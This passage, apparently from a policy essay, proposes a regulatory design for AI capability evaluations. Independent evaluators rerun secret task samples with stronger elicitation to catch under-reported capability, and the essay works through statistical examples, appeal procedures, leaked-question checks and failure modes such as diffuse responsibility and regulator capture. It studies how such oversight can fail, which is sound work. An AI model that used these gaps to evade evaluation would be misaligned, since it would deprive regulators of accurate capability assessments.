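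In the invented case, the developer would report that the model solved 47 of 100 practice tasks. The evaluator would then run 30 secret tasks with its own tools and a larger token budget, and the rules would require a full test if the model solved at least 17 of them. If the model's true success rate with strong elicitation is 68%, it would reach 17 about 93% of the time, and the regulator would probably find the error before release. If the true rate is 47%, chance alone would cause an unnecessary full test about 19% of the time. That is a fairly modest burden for a developer whose model is so close to the threshold.

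The evaluator has to do its own elicitation for this to work. If it copied the developer's tools and token budget, the model would probably perform as it did for the developer, and the sample would lead to a full test only about 19% of the time. Requiring everyone to use identical settings would make results easier to compare but this kind of error harder to find. A better standard would require a minimum effort and a full record of the settings, and leave evaluators free to try harder.

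Some errors will still come to light only after release. The statute could let any researcher submit a new result to the regulator, which would have to reply in writing within 30 days and retest the model if the evidence was strong. Neither the EU's procedures nor American administrative law now reliably gives people who fear a missed danger this kind of hearing. A company whose model was wrongly covered could use the same procedure. The evaluator could also check for leaked questions by comparing a model's scores on the practice questions with its scores on the secret ones. Precautionary safeguards would stay in force in the meantime, as long as the law set a short deadline for the retest.

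### Where it would still fail

Dividing the work can leave nobody clearly responsible for the result. After an attack, the developer could say that it followed the standard, the evaluator could say that it ran only the sample it was hired to run, and the regulator could say that nobody had warned it. Schuett and colleagues note that principles can already create gaps in responsibility by shifting part of it to companies.

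The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and during development Boeing made a flight-control system called MCAS considerably more powerful. Two crashes of the aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. An international review by aviation authorities later found that disconnected groups in the certification process had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made its implications hard to recognise. An AI regulator could reduce this danger by having one named official receive all the test results and sign a decision with reasons, though that official would still depend on what others chose to pass on.

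The design also depends heavily on the regulator, which writes the questions, sets the threshold, picks the evaluator and decides what to do about a bad result. A regulator as small as CAISI would struggle to do all this and would tend to accept whatever the developer reported. Political pressure could have the same effect. Because the questions are secret, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the test was lenient.

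The law could protect against an inactive regulator by applying the stronger safeguards automatically when the evaluator's full test puts a model over the published threshold. The safeguards would remain until the regulator lifted them with written reasons. This would give a private evaluator's result considerable legal force. American courts might accept that if the regulator could reverse the result at any time, but a regulator under pressure could use the same power to lift the safeguards.

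Every part of the design could also work as intended while the test measured the wrong thing. Repeating a sample of the tests can reveal weak elicitation or false reports, but if all the tasks use networks without defenders, the repeated tests will have the same flaw. A small biology model such as ESM3 would never reach the test, leaving no result to correct, unless someone had the power to designate it by name, as the Commission does in the EU.
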